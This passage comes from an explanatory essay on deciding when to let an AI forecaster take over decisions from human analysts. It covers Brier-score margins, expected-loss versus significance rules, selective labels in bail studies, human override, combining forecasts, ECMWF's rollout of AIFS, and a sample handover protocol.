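| Loss if an event catches the organisation unprepared | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
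| Value of the edge per decision | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The last row uses the same assumption about the price of protection as the earlier discussion of margins. Under that assumption, the value of an edge is half the edge multiplied by the loss.

Merkle and Hartman note that forecasters have more room to improve on the base rate when outcomes are more evenly balanced. An edge of 0.02 over the base rate is moderate for rate decisions but extraordinary for supplier failures. If 2% of suppliers failed, always forecasting 2% would score 0.0196, so even a perfect forecaster, scoring 0, would improve on it by less than 0.02. In some balanced fields, such as baseball, forecasters also have little room to improve because outcomes are hard to predict.

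An AI's raw edge also depends on which humans it is compared with. An AI that beats the public by 0.02 on ForecastBench is still slightly worse than superforecasters. If a firm has excellent interest-rate analysts but only one overworked buyer watching suppliers, requiring the same edge over both would hold the AI to a higher standard on interest rates.

A relative measure, such as the percentage reduction in the analysts' Brier score, adjusts for some of this. In the table, it shows how exceptional the AI would have to be on supplier failures. But the analysts' score is partly due to chance, which no forecaster can remove. If every event has a 50% chance of happening and the analysts' forecasts are always off by ten percentage points, they score 0.26. An AI that states the true probability scores 0.25, a reduction of only 4%, even though it has eliminated all the avoidable error. By contrast,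 a reduction from 0.002 to 0.001 is 50% but may have no practical value.

To measure the effect on decisions, the organisation can calculate what it would have paid on each resolved question if it had followed each forecast. Suppose a $100,000 loss has a 75% chance of happening, and the analysts say 60% while the AI says 75%, giving the AI an edge of 0.0225. If protection costs $70,000, the organisation would decline it on the analysts' forecast and buy it on the AI's, which saves $5,000 on average. If protection costs $5,000, it would buy on either forecast, so using the AI's saves nothing. If the chance is instead 10%, and the analysts say 4% while the AI says 10%, the edge is only 0.0036, but using the AI's forecast again saves $5,000 on average when protection costs $5,000.

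These savings are in dollars, so the organisation can compare them across fields, but they are much noisier than Brier scores. In the example with protection at $70,000, detecting the AI's advantage with 80% power takes about 460 questions by cost and about 210 by Brier score. If the forecasts led to different actions on only one question in ten, the cost comparison would need about 4,600 questions. A sensible compromise is to set the largest acceptable loss in dollars for all fields, use each field's costs to convert it into a Brier margin, and test against that margin with the Brier score.

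### What a new field still needs

Results from other fields can reduce the amount of local testing, up to a limit like the one for an older version's record. If the organisation knew the mean edge and the spread between fields, everything it had learned elsewhere would be worth

σ²/ω²

questions in the new field. With σ = 0.15 and ω = 0.02, that is about 56 questions. Since five fields leave the spread anywhere between 0.012 and 0.057, the true value could be as high as 160 questions or as low as seven.

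Suppose the AI is tested in the new field and leads by 0.02 there too. It takes about 150 questions from that field alone to be 95% confident that the AI's true edge there is positive. Counting its record in other fields as equivalent to 56 questions in the new one reduces this to about 96. If the AI instead trailed by 0.02 over those 96 questions, the combined estimate would be slightly negative despite the good record elsewhere.

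Even with a generous margin, the case for skipping a local test depends on the new field resembling the old ones. In the original example, the chance that the AI is no more than 0.01 worse in a new field, before any testing there, is 93% if the mean and spread are known and about 88% if they are estimated from five fields.

The organisation can gather some of the local evidence before it knows which suppliers will fail. Past records give the base rate of failure, and if the analysts wrote down their probabilities, their past Brier score is the most that any AI could improve on them. The organisation can also measure how far the AI's forecasts differ from the analysts' before deciding how many questions to ask. It can then ask the analysts what information they have that the AI doesn't. If they learn of a supplier's trouble from a phone call, the AI lacks the kind of information that Grove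 and Meehl thought helped explain the experts' few wins. The organisation should then either give the AI that information or expect the AI's advantage to be smaller than it was elsewhere.

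## Deciding when to hand over a decision

Even a good local test often ends without a clear winner. Suppose the AI leads the analysts by 0.02 on 100 independent questions about suppliers, with a standard error of 0.015. The one-sided p-value is 0.09, so the lead isn't significant. The organisation still has to choose whose forecasts to use next week, and staying with the analysts could also be a mistake.

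### Significance or expected loss

One rule is to hand a decision to the AI only after it has outperformed the analysts by a statistically significant margin, which puts the burden of proof on the AI. The other is to use whichever forecaster has the lower expected loss given the evidence so far, even if there is little of it.

In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton defended the second rule for decisions about paying for new treatments. He argued that the choice should depend only on the average net benefit. A health service that rejects the treatment with the higher expected benefit because the difference isn't statistically significant gives up health that its patients could have had. In his view, uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more evidence.

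Choosing a significance threshold implies a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other. If the organisation began with no strong opinion about whether the AI or its analysts were better, requiring 95% confidence makes sense when a wrong handover would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly keeping the analysts. That is true of some handovers, but the customary 5% threshold isn't based on anyone's estimate of the harm.

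### A Bayesian example

To apply the expected-loss rule, the organisation needs a view of the AI's edge before the test. Suppose it thought the AI was probably about as good as its analysts, with a bell curve centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Bayes' rule then shrinks the observed lead towards zero:

expected edge = 0.02 × 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.015²) = 0.006.

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.008, so the AI has about a 77% chance of being better. A lead of 0.025, just large enough to be statistically significant, would have raised that chance only to 82%.

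Under the earlier assumption about the price of protection, an edge of 0.006 is worth about $308 per decision when the possible loss is $100,000. An organization that makes 200 such decisions a year and follows the significance rule gives up about $61,500 a year, before any saving on salaries.

But a wrong handover may do more harm than a year of slightly worse forecasts. There is a 23% chance that the AI is worse, and the table adds a one-off cost for that case.

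| If the handover proves wrong | One-off cost | Expected first-year benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysts, still in post, take over again | $0 | $62,000 | Hand over |
| The organisation rehires an analyst | $100,000 | $39,000 | Hand over |
| It rebuilds the team | $250,000 | $4,000 | Nearly even |
| It loses a major client | $500,000 | −$53,000 | Keep the analysts |
| It loses its licence to operate | $5 million | −$1.1 million | Keep the analysts |

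The same 77% is high enough for the first two handovers but too low for the last two. The table's standard for the AI is a little strict, since a tiny shortfall would be unlikely to lose anyone a client.

The answer also depends on the organisation's starting opinion. If it had expected the AI to be worse by 0.01, with the same standard deviation, the chance that the AI is better would be 46% after the test, and the analysts would keep the decision even if wrongly handing it over were no worse than wrongly keeping it. If it had started with a vaguer opinion, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance would be 88%. Because people with such different starting opinions will draw different conclusions from the same 100 questions, the organisation should write down its own before the test, along with how bad each kind of mistake would be.

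### The case for a burden of proof

The expected-loss rule does not account for flaws in the test unless someone corrects for them. Adding questions reduces the standard error but not any bias in how the questions were chosen. If the organisation suspects that its test overstated the AI's edge by 0.01, the expected edge halves to 0.003, and the chance that the AI is better falls to 64%.

If any lead over human judgment is enough to hand over a decision, vendors can also exploit the rule by testing many versions of an AI and showing only the one with the luckiest results. A careful Bayesian would correct for this, but only if the vendor disclosed the other versions. A fixed threshold is a cruder defence, but it is harder to persuade a committee to abandon it.

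Analysts who stop forecasting may lose the skill they would need to check the AI or replace it. It is unclear how quickly this happens. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a large review of experiments on people working with AI, cautions that its estimates don't establish how such work affects skill retention. The risk of losing skill is a better reason to keep some analysts forecasting than to refuse every handover.

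When nobody would otherwise have made a forecast, an AI only has to be more useful than a guess or a base rate, because it isn't replacing human judgment. For example, Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecast about a project to end the common cold took five minutes and cost him $8 in credits. He estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

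### When waiting is worth its price

More evidence is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose a mistake costs nothing extra, so the organisation would hand over today. There is only a 6% chance that another 100 questions would turn the AI's expected edge negative and lead the organisation to keep the analysts instead. Averaged over all possible results, those questions would improve a year of decisions by about $1,100. Collecting them at 25 a month takes four months, during which the organisation forgoes about $20,500 by staying with the analysts.

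If a mistake would cost $500,000, the organisation would keep the analysts today, so it loses nothing by waiting. The next 100 questions have a 37% chance of giving a result good enough for a handover. The table shows the value of more evidence for a year of decisions, assuming each question costs $50 to ask and resolve.

| More questions | Time needed | Value if a mistake costs nothing extra | Value if it costs $500,000 | Price |
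|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | $1,100 | $22,000 | $5,000 |
| 400 | 16 months | $5,200 | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 months | $7,900 | $57,000 | $50,000 |

With the $500,000 cost, 400 questions give the best return of the three options. But few models stay on sale for 16 months, so the organisation may be able to use only 100 or 150. Without that cost, none of the three is worth buying.

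A handover can also cut off the supply of evidence, because no new paired differences can be collected once the analysts stop forecasting. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) deals with this kind of problem by treating approval of a treatment and research into it as linked decisions, since costs already incurred can't be recovered if later evidence is bad. A treatment can therefore look worthwhile on average and still be worth delaying. An organisation that keeps its analysts forecasting a sample of questions can hand over earlier, because it can still find out if the handover was a mistake.

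### When better forecasts don't improve decisions

So far, we have valued an edge by assuming that someone acts on the forecast and that the outcome becomes known whatever they decide, but often it doesn't. For example, an organisation that turns down a new supplier never learns whether that supplier would have failed to deliver.

Past human choices determine which cases have a known outcome, which can make an AI look more accurate than it is. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 candidate suppliers a 10% chance of failing. The analysts meet them all and turn down 25 that worry them. Of the 75 they accept, 10% fail, so the AI looks perfectly calibrated. But if 40% of the rejected suppliers would have failed, the true rate among the 100 is 17.5%, and an AI choosing by itself would have signed them all.

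Bail is the standard example. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, a court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) partly overcomes this problem in a study of New York City arrests by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. An algorithm can pick ten more to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are all known, so the researchers can compare them with the outcomes for the stricter judge's 80.

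"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated from simulated bail policies that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. The method requires that judges receive similar cases. It can test the effect of jailing more of the defendants whom lenient judges released, but not of releasing those they jailed, because nobody can observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

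*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, judges saw the recommendation of a risk assessment system. The system used a defendant's age and eight or so facts about past offences to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, but their error rate was unchanged.

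Randomisation lets researchers compare two groups' error rates even though some outcomes are missing. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, which the court sees, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved, which it doesn't. The number of unnecessary bail demands equals the number of defendants who would have behaved if released, minus the number who were released and did behave. The first number is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

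The study also put limits on how well the system would have performed without a judge. It would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed hearings and violent crime, mostly by requiring bail from people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

The two studies tested different systems, so their results are compatible. The Wisconsin recommendation also combined the risk scores with a local view of how much risk to accept, so a reasonable forecast could still have led to bail too often. An organisation should have the AI supply a probability and let the people responsible for the consequences set the threshold for action.

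A recommendation can also change behaviour without adding information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a period when bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because the judge can point to the recommendation if a release goes badly. Analysts could rely on an AI's number for the same reason.

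### Silent running and limited authority

The safest first step is to have the AI make forecasts that are hidden from the analysts, who continue to decide. Nobody acts on the forecasts, so they can't change the outcomes, and the analysts can't copy them. This doesn't solve the selective labels problem, however, because the organisation still sees outcomes only for the suppliers the analysts chose. To learn about the others, it could sign a few small contracts with randomly chosen suppliers that the analysts would have turned down.

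The next step is to give the AI authority over some of the decisions. The table of one-off costs suggests starting with choices that are small, frequent and easy to reverse. Success with these supports extending the AI's authority to similar decisions. It is little evidence of how the AI would handle the rare disasters discussed earlier, so decisions that risk them should stay outside its authority even after a year without a mistake.

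### Human override

The best argument for letting people overrule the AI is that they sometimes know a decisive fact it lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, without the information that he has just broken his leg. But people think they have found such a fact far more often than they have.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) examined bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. In those cases, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would therefore lose the better decisions of these skilled judges, but letting every judge override would make decisions worse overall.

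Alexander gives an example of how hard it is to judge one's own decision to override an AI. He asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside the range in which AI forecasters are probably good. He may be right, but he set the limits of that range after seeing the forecasts, and he admitted that he had rejected the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

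An organisation can start by allowing people to override the AI only if they write down a specific fact that the AI didn't have. It can then score both forecasts. If it makes 200 decisions a year and people override one in ten, it will have only 20 cases a year to compare. If overrides typically move a forecast by 0.30 and the events are at even odds, even a perfect overrider would need about 70 overrides to show an advantage reliably. The organisation will therefore have to judge overrides as a whole long before it can judge each person who makes them.

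### Averaging the forecasts

Averaging needs no one to decide who is right. For an AI forecast p and a human forecast b, some algebra on the Brier score gives

score of the average = average of the two scores − (p − b)²/4.

Lower scores are better, so the average of the two forecasts scores better than the two forecasters do on average, whatever the outcome. Alur and colleagues use the same property to explain why their system combines many runs.

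Suppose the forecasts in the Bayesian example are 0.15 apart. Averaging them is then expected to beat the analysts by half the AI's edge plus 0.0056, or 0.0087, compared with 0.006 for a full handover. Averaging does worse than the analysts only if the AI's true edge is below −0.011, which has about a 2% chance, while a handover has a 23% chance of doing worse. But the organisation still has to pay its analysts. On 200 decisions a year, averaging is worth about $25,500 more than a handover, so it is the cheaper choice only if keeping the analysts costs less than that or a wrong handover would be expensive.

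An AI that forecasts worse than an existing method can still improve the forecast when the two are combined. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four language models, without web search, on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecast's, but a weighted combination of model and existing forecasts improved on the existing forecast by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The weights were based on earlier results, since equal weights could have made the forecast worse with models that much weaker. The system used the existing forecast alone until it had 150 resolved questions to learn from.

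Showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved the improvement in Brier score they could add, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The AI and the analysts should therefore forecast separately before anyone combines their forecasts. These were backtests, though each forecast date was at least a month after the model's stated cutoff.

The wider evidence on people working with AI is less favourable. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. The 2026 update covers newer experiments on generative AI, with little overlap between the two sets. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

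| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with an AI's help, but the pair usually does worse than the stronger partner would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, the pair outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds in forecasting, keeping a human in the loop becomes less useful as the AI improves.

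Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the search and extracted the data, with limited human checking. Still, the two reviews agree on the direction even though they overlap so little.

These results don't count against averaging, because averaging fixes the weights in advance, while in many such experiments a person sees the AI's answer and decides how much of it to use. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, pooled answers from people and AI systems were more accurate than those of either group, because the two made different kinds of mistake. The 2026 update also found, in an exploratory analysis, better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task.

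### How the European weather centre adopted AI

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to 35 countries, made its AI model, AIFS, part of its official service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The centre still runs its own physics-based model, IFS, alongside AIFS. It described the two as complementary and let national weather services and other users decide which suited them.

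AIFS had already run experimentally for some months while users sent in comments. Its record since then shows why an average score wouldn't have been enough to decide whether to rely on it. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that it forecast a roughly once-in-a-century snowfall on the US Gulf Coast four days ahead but still struggled with small-scale extremes. ECMWF training slides show that it underestimated the strongest winds in Storm Amy in October 2025, as it had in earlier storms. A shipping company exposed to strong winds could therefore reasonably choose a different model from a solar farm.

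An AI can also depend on the system it replaces, which a comparison of scores doesn't reveal. AIFS starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of current conditions. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that an upgrade to that estimate raised the first version's temperature errors by up to 20%, although nobody had changed the AI. The centre retrained the AI on the new data and released both upgrades together. Similarly, an AI that reads the analysts' reports could get worse after the analysts have gone.

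The centre is still cautious with each new use. On 4 December 2026 it announced an experimental AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that skill at this range comes largely from events that happen only a few times a year, so one year of forecasts isn't enough to assess it. The developers left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data so that they would have more cases to test the model on.

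Few organisations have the centre's advantages. It can check its forecasts every day against observations from all over the world, and the forecasts don't affect the weather. It also never had to choose between the two models, whereas an organisation that wants to save its analysts' salaries has to choose between the analysts and the AI.

### A sample protocol

Suppose a company must decide, for each incoming shipment, whether to reserve replacement stock in case the goods arrive more than a week late. Reserving stock doesn't affect the shipment, so the company finds out whether the goods were that late whatever it decides. The figures below are invented.

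| Item | What the company agrees before the trial |
|---|---|
| Question source | Every shipment, about 100 a month. The warehouse's arrival record settles the outcome. |
| Baseline | The analysts' probabilities, made in their usual way. Neither side sees the other's forecast. |
| Score and margin | Brier score. The AI may be worse by less than 0.01. |
| Evidence | 830 shipments from at least 280 separate events, counting shipments on the same route in the same week as one event. |
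| Interim step | After 200 shipments, an independent reviewer checks the scores. If the average of the two forecasts has beaten the analysts, the company acts on the average. If the AI's 90% interval is entirely below −0.01, the trial ends. |
| Stopping rule | One final analysis after 830 shipments. Nobody else sees the scores before then. |
| Handover | The AI decides if its 90% interval, allowing for shared events, is entirely above −0.01. |
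| Limits | Analysts keep any decision with more than $50,000 at stake. They can override the AI elsewhere if they record a fact it lacked. |
| Monitoring | Analysts continue to forecast a random quarter of shipments without seeing the AI's numbers. |
| Withdrawal | Analysts take over the same day if the monitoring chart raises an alarm, the vendor changes the model without a side-by-side test, or a war or strike closes a main route. |
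| Expiry | The AI's authority ends after 12 months unless the company renews it. |

The margin comes from the costs. Running out of stock costs about $10,000, so a shortfall of 0.01 costs an average of $50 per shipment, or $60,000 a year. The handover would save $90,000 a year in analysts' time, after monitoring costs.

The required number of shipments is estimated from a short pilot, in which the two forecasts typically differed by 0.10 and 30% of shipments were late. These figures give a variance of about 0.0084 for the paired difference, so an AI exactly as good as the analysts needs about 520 independent shipments for an 80% chance of passing. With three shipments per event and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number rises to 830, or just over eight months of deliveries. Because the trial takes that long, the vendor has to agree to keep the tested version available throughout the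 trial and the following year.

The protocol uses both rules. Acting on the average after 200 shipments follows the expected-loss rule, since the analysts are still there and the company can stop at any time. The full handover has to meet a burden of proof, because by then most of the analysts will have moved to other work.
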